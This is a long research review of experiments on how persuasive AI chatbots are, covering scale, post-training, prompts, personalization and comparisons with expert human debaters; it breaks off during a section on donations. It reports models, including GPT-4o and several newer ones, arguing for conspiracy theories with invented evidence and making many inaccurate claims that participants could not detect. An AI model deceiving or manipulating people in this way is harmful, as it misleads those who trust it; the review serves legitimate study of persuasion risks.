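This study is weak evidence that fine-tuning works better than Hackenburg and colleagues found. It started with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so training on ordinary arguments may only have repaired the model's writing, whereas the Llama models in the British study could already hold a competent conversation. GPT-4 was also no more persuasive than the neutral text, even with a persuasive prompt and personal data about the reader. That conflicts with most other research and raises doubts about how sensitive the experiment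 was. The study was not preregistered.

Learning from preferences could also still help. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.03 extends up to roughly 0.24, almost as large as the gain from fine-tuning. The preference pairs also came from the same few thousand ratings as the fine-tuning data, a small dataset compared with the 56,283 conversations used to train the British reward model.

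### Two versions of GPT-4o

The largest gain from post-training came from OpenAI, which, as far as outsiders know, was not trying to make its model more persuasive. Its March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although Hackenburg and colleagues assign both the same training compute. That figure averages over conversations with and without the reward model. The gap between the two versions as OpenAI released them was 3.15pp.

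The scale slope of 1.59pp per tenfold increase in compute gives a way to express this gap:

3.50 / 1.59 ≈ 2.2 orders of magnitude, and 10^2.2 ≈ 160.

If the gain had come from size alone, OpenAI would have needed about 160 times as much training compute. With the smaller gap of 3.15pp, it would have needed closer to 100 times as much.

These multiples depend on an uncertain slope and three assumptions. The slope's 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13 puts the 160 anywhere from about 44 to almost 1,900. The first assumption is that the straight line continues well past the data, since 160 times GPT-4o's estimated compute is about 13 times the estimate for Grok-3, the largest model in the study. The second is that the slope holds for commercial models, but the slope measured among them was only 0.32 and might be zero. The third is that the two versions differ only in post-training, which outsiders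 can't check. I would take the 160 only as a sign that the gap is large compared with what scale usually delivers.

### Eight ways to instruct a model

Changing a model's instructions takes almost no effort. In all three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each persuading model one of eight prompts, most drawn from research on human persuasion. The table shows how each prompt compared with the basic one across all experiments, and how many fact-checkable claims models made per conversation in the third experiment.

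| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Difference from basic (pp) | Claims per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical elements from British parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
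| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's core values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt had an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. On the ten issues of the first experiment, the debate prompt had a slightly larger effect than the information prompt, though the difference could be noise.

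Moral reframing and deep canvassing may still work when people use them, despite the models' poor results with both. Deep canvassing comes from long doorstep conversations between people, and a model that spends the first few turns of a chat asking questions has little time left to argue when the chat is limited to ten turns. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people may find a machine less empathetic, which would weaken a strategy that depends on listening.

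### Information density and accuracy

Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The team used GPT-4o to count them, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect among all conditions in the study, and 75% among commercial models.

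This makes the supply of facts the best single explanation so far for what makes a chatbot persuasive, but it is incomplete. The prompts were assigned at random but the number of claims was not, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change the tone or length of the replies. The norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was no more persuasive. The number of claims also explains little of the reward model's effect on the Llama models. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30pp each accounts for about 0.35pp of the 2.32pp gain. The rest may come from better-chosen claims or better answers to objections.

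More claims also meant a larger share of wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated every claim from 0 to 100, and the team counted those above 50 as accurate. Overall, 81% passed. In the third experiment, the information prompt made all four commercial models more persuasive and less accurate:

| Model | Effect, other prompts → information prompt (pp) | Claims | Share accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
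| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

The table also suggests where the GPT-4o gap came from. Even without the information prompt, the March version made more than three times as many claims as the August version, and a smaller share of them were accurate.

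Post-training showed a milder form of the same trade-off. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models. Fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. But among models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive, so a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate.

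The evidence suggests that the false claims are a by-product of making so many claims, rather than a source of persuasion. When the team told the 405-billion-parameter Llama to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary information prompt (−0.73pp, not significant). This was a weak test, because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 points. Grok-3 provides stronger evidence. It made the most claims of any model in the table and got more than half of them wrong under the information prompt, yet it was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Across the third experiment, conditions with more inaccurate claims were less persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

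### Arguing for conspiracy theories

On most political issues, a model can find true facts for either side. Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether persuasion depends on the truth, because the facts mostly favour one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again.

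In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards and gave it permission to invent evidence. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o did about as well, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not significant in either experiment.

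These numbers are before-to-after changes with no control group, so they are not directly comparable with the British results. Earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change among people who chatted about something unrelated, which suggests that most of the movement was real. In the first experiment, large shifts towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, which the averages do not show. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

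The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. GPT-4o still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6, roughly two-thirds less than before. Part of this reduction arose because the model made no real attempt to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote one. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the others, the model kept 64% of its earlier promoting effect. A speaker can still mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment and treat its results as exploratory.

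This differs from the British finding that fabrication didn't help, probably because the topics differ in how much true evidence is available. A model arguing about rail fares or immigration has plenty of real evidence for its side and gains little from inventing more. The researchers' fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the conspiracy theories as false, so a model that has to argue for them accurately soon runs short of evidence.

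Newer models mostly produced similar results. When told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly didn't comply. Claude had the largest effect of the three and the lowest share of false claims (41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini), which is further evidence that the models' persuasiveness doesn't come from false claims.

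The harm in this setting seems easier to undo than the averages suggest. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, participants in the first experiment believed their theory less than they had at the start. People were also more cautious in public than in private. A conversation arguing against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while Claude, Gemini and Grok raised that share by only 4 to 9 points when they argued for the theory.

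### All the methods together

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what someone could achieve by using every method at once. They fitted a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of persuading model, post-training, prompt and personalization, then measured how far participants moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. The average shift was 15.9 percentage points, against 9.4 across all conditions. Among participants who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points. The 500 conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall.

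The 15.9pp is the best result among the combinations the team had tested by May 2025, and a newer model or a better reward model could exceed it. Getting close to it took little skill, since GPT-4.5 with the information prompt reached 15.5pp, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model.

### A jump or a second curve

The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is an abrupt change relative to compute. The scaling trend predicts no difference between models of equal scale, but a 3.5-point gap appeared in less than eight months. The reward model's effect on the small Llama also departs from the trend. Both effects are modest in absolute terms, though, and larger or better-prompted models could reach the same levels of persuasiveness.

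The inputs behind these gains can also vary gradually. For example, a reward model can pick the best draft from a batch of any size. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 drafts is on average 1.63 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical one, the best of 20 is 1.87 more persuasive, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 more persuasive. Going from 20 drafts to 1,000 takes fifty times as much computation but less than doubles the gain. Real reward models make mistakes, which lowers these gains, but the diminishing returns look much like those from scale.

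A second gradual curve is therefore more likely, but nobody has measured one. Doing so would require testing the same model after, say, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 training conversations, or with different numbers of drafts. The experiments with 12 and 20 drafts can't be used to plot the curve because they also differed in other ways, including most of the models. For a developer's general post-training, it isn't clear what to put on the horizontal axis, since outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed.

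Forecasting is also difficult because combined gains don't always equal the sum of the separate ones. In the third experiment, the information prompt increased the persuasive effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by about 1.9 percentage points. The same increase would have given GPT-4.5 an effect of 12.3 points, but its effect with the prompt was 15.5 points. The extra 3 points (95% interval 1.4 to 4.9) are about as large as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, and they came from an instruction that the researchers had already tested on an older model.

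## Personalizing arguments to the listener

Personalization means adapting an argument to data about the individual listener. Campaigns and companies already hold much of this data, and a language model can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. In an example Hackenburg and Margetts give in *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, a 28-year-old liberal woman with a degree and no religion might receive a very different message than a 61-year-old religious conservative man who never went to college. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) point out in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that software could already guess people's personalities from their Facebook likes or card spending. Until recently, though, a human still had to write each version of the message.

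Choosing a different argument for each person only helps if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose a campaign has two messages and two equally large groups of voters. One message moves younger voters by 8 points and older voters by 4, and the other does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves voters by 6 points on average, while sending each group its better message moves them by 8, so targeting adds 2 points. But if the first message moves both groups by 7 points and the second moves both by 5, everyone should get the first one, and targeting by age adds nothing. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites several studies in which political messages moved different groups in much the same way, and one large study in which targeting had a clear advantage, but only on some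 issues.

### What 81.2% and 64.4% mean

The best-known evidence that personalization works comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants argued a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

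When GPT-4 had personal data on the people it debated, its odds of bringing them closer to its side were 81.2% higher than those of a human opponent without such data (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a human opponent brings 30% of people closer to their side, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a probability of 0.78/1.78, or 44%. The same increase in odds would raise 10% to only 17%.

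The 64.4% is the same result in another form:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

The 64% figure comes from comparing pairs of people, one who debated the personalized GPT-4 and one who debated a human. In the example, 44% of those who debated GPT-4 and 30% of those who debated a human end up agreeing with their opponent. At those rates, only the person who debated GPT-4 ends up agreeing in 31% of pairs, and only the person who debated a human does in 17%. In the other 52%, both agree or neither does. GPT-4 is therefore the more persuasive opponent in 31 of every 48 pairs with different outcomes, or about 64%.

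Neither number is the share of people who changed their minds, although Dalmiere and colleagues call the 64.4% a success rate. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) makes a different mistake, describing Salvi's result as models being about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's data. That sounds like a comparison with the same model without the data, but the comparison was with a human.

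To isolate the effect of personalization, we need to compare GPT-4 with and without personal data. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 they withdrew that claim because of a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Author Correction*, 2026). The odds were 48.7% higher with personal data, but the 95% interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). With 150 debates per condition, the experiment was too small to tell whether personalization helped a good deal or not at all.

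In a simpler analysis, personalized GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. But participants in every condition except the personalized GPT-4 one tended to move towards the side they had been arguing for, so part of that advantage reflects people hardening their views when they debated a human. A control group with no debate would not have hardened its views in this way.

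### Comparing with a generic message

Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues used ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model to write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular psychological traits, such as extraversion or a strong sense of loyalty. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

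Most of these tests measured whether people with a trait liked the message written for that trait more than other people did. Extraverts might prefer an extraverted iPhone ad to an introverted one but like an ordinary ad just as much. Only the last study compared personalized ads with generic ones. The researchers already knew the 297 participants' personalities and had ChatGPT write ads aimed at each person's most extreme trait. People who saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. Neither difference was significant for Nike sneakers.

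The generic version in that study was a weak baseline. Its prompt asked only for a short ad, and the three personalized examples that Matz and colleagues print are all noticeably longer than the generic one. The extra detail may have made the trip sound more attractive to readers of any personality. Participants also didn't have to pay for anything.

Hackenburg and Margetts used a stronger generic message. They had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages for 8,587 Americans, live and one at a time. Some participants received a message based on between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, religion or party. Others received one based on false facts, or one for which GPT-4 had no personal data but had instructions to choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. A control group read nothing. The persuasive effects were:

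| Issue | Accurate data (pp) | No data (pp) | False data (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the personalized messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). That P-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.9 percentage points for the benefit of personalization, so a large benefit is unlikely in this setting. Each additional fact about the reader added an estimated 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

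In the NATO results, accurately targeted messages did 4.7 points better than messages targeted using false data, but 2.8 points worse than the generic message. Much of the apparent benefit of matching a message to its reader may therefore be the harm done by a mismatch. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in donation appeals. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person consistently did worst, while correctly personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies.

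Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may be the ones that appeal to everyone. GPT-4 may also have represented particular groups' beliefs too crudely, so that its tailored messages seemed stereotyped. Two members of Matz's team warned against reading too much into the null result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that it did not show AI personalization to be ineffective, since they had tested one model with one kind of prompt.

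### Personalized conversations

A conversation gives a model more chances to use what it knows about someone. Timm and colleagues tested this, along with the use of invented statistics, on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each of their 33 participants took part in four debates and read two arguments, all on different topics. The table gives the estimated share of people who moved in the intended direction, whereas the 64.4% above is not a share of people.

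| Format | Moved in the intended direction |
| --- | --- |
| Debate, basic prompt | 43% |
| Debate, personalized | 34% |
| Debate, fabricated statistics allowed | 44% |
| Debate, personalized with fabricated statistics | 51% |
| Written argument by a human | 32% |
| Written argument by GPT-4o-mini | 46% |

Timm and colleagues emphasize the contrast between 51% and 32%, but each figure has a margin of error of about 17 points. The two formats also differed in almost every way. The 51% figure came from a debate in which three instances of a model planned each reply together, while the 32% figure came from a text written by a human. So the result can't show that personalization and false statistics reinforce each other.

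Personalization alone did worse than the basic prompt, though again the difference could be noise. Timm and colleagues noticed that the model used much of its personalized replies to sympathize with the listener and restate the listener's opinion, which left less room for facts. That would fit the finding that information density is the best single predictor of how persuasive a chatbot is.

The British conversation experiments were far larger. Hackenburg and colleagues personalized their chatbots in three ways. They put the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it into the prompt. They also fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information plus nine demographic and political facts. Finally, they gave the same data to a reward model that chose among draft replies. Across all methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (95% interval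 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point.

This is convincing evidence that personalizing arguments makes them slightly more persuasive. Based on the pooled scaling slope from the same experiments, the gain is a little smaller than that from doubling compute. The information prompt added about five times as much as personalization and needed no personal data.

However, the experiment measured only the benefit of having personal data in advance. The chatbots without it could still adapt to what participants wrote, over seven turns on average. By the third or fourth turn, someone arguing about immigration has probably revealed much of what a profile would contain. The Hackenburg and Margetts experiment also found no benefit from advance data in single messages, where it could matter more because the reader has no chance to reply.

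### Why the findings seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared personalization with different things. The large advantage in the debate study was relative to a human. Most of Matz's effects were relative to messages written for people with different traits. The two largest experiments compared a personalized model with the same model given a strong generic prompt. Their results are compatible, since a true benefit of 0.43 points lies inside the interval from Hackenburg and Margetts. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

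The studies also measure different outcomes. Matz's participants rated how persuasive an ad seemed, as did participants in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which found higher ratings for real Facebook ads that matched the reader's personality. People can find a message persuasive without changing their opinion. Among Matz's participants, the effects were generally weaker for willingness to pay than for ratings.

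Small experiments exaggerate the conflict further, because an effect must look large to be statistically significant in a small sample. A study with a few dozen participants has almost no chance of detecting a benefit of half a point, so any significant benefit it reports will be large.

The kind of data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Matz's team used personality, while Hackenburg and Margetts used the demographic and political facts that a campaign can find in a voter database. Personality may be more useful, at least for advertising holidays. But the British chatbots were given participants' own reasons for their opinions, which seem more relevant to a political argument than either kind of data, and this made them only slightly more persuasive.

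### User histories and physiological signals

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Its system searches a person's old posts for anything relevant to the current topic, summarizes it, and predicts whether a given reply will change their mind. This raised the F1 score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 33% to 47%. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the successful replies with few false alarms.

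The study tested only prediction, and nobody used the profiles to persuade anyone. The improvement was also smaller than it looks from the F1 scores. The chance that the model would rank a successful reply above an unsuccessful one rose only from 65% to 68%, and with GPT-4o mini it fell slightly. Which parts of someone's history were useful depended on the topic. For two of the three models, older methods of summarizing a user's history gave lower F1 scores than using no history. That may help explain why a fixed list of demographic facts helps a persuader so little.

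*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du et al., 2026) reports that giving the persuader a profile of its listener raised persuasion scores by 18% on average. The listeners were language models playing characters, and another copy of the same model did the scoring. The profile in effect told the persuader what character the listener was playing, so the gain is weak evidence about how people would respond.

Of these 2026 studies, only *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in human opinion. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received data on their heart rate and pupil size at every turn. Participants didn't know this until halfway through the session. Before they knew, they rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across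 the whole session, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its side when it had the data (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07), or 9.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. They moved towards the model's side in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect, which is more than twenty times the British estimate and would be alarming if it held up. With 24 people, the interval runs from almost nothing to 18 points on the larger scale. The conversations also differed in more than the sensor data, because the model was told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone only when the sensors were on. It asked fewer questions in those conversations, with a question mark in 68% of its replies compared with 92% when the sensors were off. Each reply could have only two sentences, so a question took up much of the space for argument.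 A better control would give the model the same instructions with somebody else's heartbeat data, much as Hackenburg and Margetts used false demographic data.

### Memory, attachment and learning from reactions

Except for the headset study, which used four short conversations, these experiments tested brief encounters between people and a persuader they had no earlier relationship with. A chatbot that someone has used every day for a year may remember what they said in a bad week and could learn which of its suggestions they followed, and they may have grown fond of it. No large experiment has measured how much any of these advantages adds to persuasion. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalization over time, includes a chatbot with memory and describes an earlier trial that varied a chatbot's access to past chats. That trial measured users' wellbeing and how likeable and engaging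 they found the chatbot, but not whether it could change their politics.

The small measured effects of personalization suggest that people's responses to political arguments don't differ much in ways that today's models can predict. If those differences don't exist, remembering more about each person won't help a model choose better arguments. But a year of conversation might reveal differences that a list of nine facts and a short written explanation cannot.

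Learning from one person's reactions is possible in principle. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for selling insurance that keeps a record of how well logical, emotional and other strategies have worked on each persona, a profile that stands in for a customer, and retrieves lessons from earlier conversations. With real people, the difficulty is noise. Suppose one strategy works 3 points better than another on a particular person, but that person's measured change varies from one conversation to the next with a standard deviation of 15 points. After n conversations with each strategy, the standard error of the difference is

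15 × √(2/n),

which falls to 1.5 points, half the difference it needs to detect, only when n reaches 200. At one conversation a day, that would take more than a year. A system could learn faster from the person's response to each individual message, or by pooling data from similar people. Pooling, however, finds what works on a type of person, and that is where the measured gains have been small.

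These results apply least to people who are emotionally attached to a chatbot. Someone may accept a trusted companion's advice without examining the argument at all, so evidence about the choice of arguments is a poor guide to how much their views would change. Participants who talked to a chatbot for nine minutes also had no time to form an attachment.

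## Language models compared with human persuaders and political ads

The scaling experiments compare models with one another, so to judge whether an effect of 8 or 15 percentage points is large, we also need to know how persuasive people are under similar conditions. Early comparisons found that language models and human writers were about equally persuasive. By 2026, models were beating championship debaters in typed conversation, though part of that change came from the rules they competed under.

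### Early comparisons

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai et al., 2025) tested policy messages of under 200 words written by OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They changed attitudes on issues such as smoking and gun control about as much as messages written by people. But as Hackenburg and Ibrahim pointed out, the human writers were non-experts from online crowdsourcing platforms, whose work can be poor.

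The *GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although the model did better in three of twelve cases. In spoken conversation, GPT-4o shifted opinions only 65% as much as a human partner did.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was g = 0.02, where g is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, models were ahead by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +2.5 points implied by the P-value of 0.53. An older meta-analysis of 121 experiments, summarized in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking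 Cessation Campaigns?*, also found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes.

The average of 0.02 combines very different comparisons. Five of its twelve estimates are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and two of those are readers' ratings of how effective a vaccination message seemed. Nearly half of the participants come from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier paper by Chen and colleagues, which compared text chatbots with a human advocate on video and with real campaign ads. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. They found that the model, format and subject together explained 82% of the variation between studies, but fitting that many factors to twelve estimates can produce a close fit by chance.

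### A quiz with money at stake

People may not try very hard to persuade others when they have nothing to gain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid human persuaders when they succeeded. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and also earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, 708 of them chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who tried to steer them towards one of the two answers. For each question, a random draw decided whether that was the right or the wrong answer.

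Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. Someone who ignored the persuader would match a randomly chosen answer about half the time, so Claude gained about 17.5 points over chance and the humans about 10. Claude's lead over the humans was larger when they argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5). People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude.

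Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost roughly a point with each question, while the humans stayed level. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before they had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, and 60.5% of the time afterward. They apparently learned to distrust Claude, which people have little chance to do in a single conversation about one issue.

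A follow-up found that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better than they were at misleading people. Not every strong model of the time, then, had outperformed paid laypeople.

### Debaters, tournament winners and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison so far. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. Three of the four experiments used much the same design as the 2025 conversation study, again with British policy proposals, but some participants talked to a person instead of an AI. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. An active control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were six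 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations during the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
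| Professional canvassers | 19 | The list of issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 laypeople who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten issues. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performer in each of these three groups won £1,000.

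No individual persuader clearly matched the AI either. The highest individual estimate was 9.9pp, while the AI averaged 13.9pp in the first two experiments. This gap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a typical debater had only about 18 conversations and the statistical model pulls such noisy results towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 individual results were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level, compared with about 16 expected by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

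Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer, with 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0pp (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1pp. The AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0pp in this analysis, rather than 4.6pp, because it estimates the AI's effect separately for each experiment.

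The chat rules probably put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders, so we can't infer from the results how a model compares with a friend or a family doctor.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

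In these conversations, the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length of the AI's replies and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one.

Models follow a word limit only loosely, so the team reset the target every day to bring the overall average to the debaters' level. If E is the average they wanted, M the model's average so far and p the share of the sample already collected, the next target was

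(E − pM) / (1 − p).

For example, if the goal is an average of 51 words and the first half averaged 60, the target for the second half would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0pp, interval −1.7 to +1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2pp more persuasive than the restricted one. Both limits applied at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of length.

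The likely reason is information density, which the 2025 conversation study already linked to persuasion. The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they learned each fell by almost 12 points, about twice the drop in ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

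The earlier study found about 0.30pp of extra persuasion per claim. At that rate, going from 12 claims to 37 should add 25 × 0.30 = 7.5pp, but it added 4.2. The two studies used different models and issues, so this is only a rough check. It does suggest that claims have diminishing returns, as scale does. On a logarithmic curve through those two points, each doubling of the number of claims adds

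4.2 × ln(2) / ln(37/12) ≈ 2.6pp.

The number of claims explains less than the same curve suggests. The 54% increase implies that the coached debaters made about 4 or 5 claims per conversation, so the restricted AI made more than twice as many. The curve predicts that the AI would be about 3.7pp more persuasive, but the two were equally persuasive. Perhaps good debaters choose better claims or present them more effectively. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their data don't show why claims help. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

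Other research supports the role of information, with exceptions. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot in a *Nature* study of voters became far less persuasive when it was stopped from using facts. In tests by Chen and colleagues, though, a prompt that asked for information raised Claude's effect from 0.26 to 0.39 points on their attitude scale but lowered that of OpenAI's model from 0.40 to 0.25. The quiz study suggested another explanation for Claude's success, its use of extreme words such as "completely". But in the expert study the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive, so confident wording is unlikely to be the general reason.

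Tom Stafford, a psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, sees the role of facts in persuasion as good news about human reasonableness. I think he is half right. People do seem to respond to reasons, but participants in the expert study could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

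Techdirt also expects models to become still more persuasive because their speed and range of knowledge keep improving. More speed would add little, because reading the model's messages already takes up about half of the typical 14-minute conversation. Six messages of 294 words come to about 1,800 words, which take around seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute. People would soon lose patience with a model that wrote twice as much.

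### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser (one of 18), or a model that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

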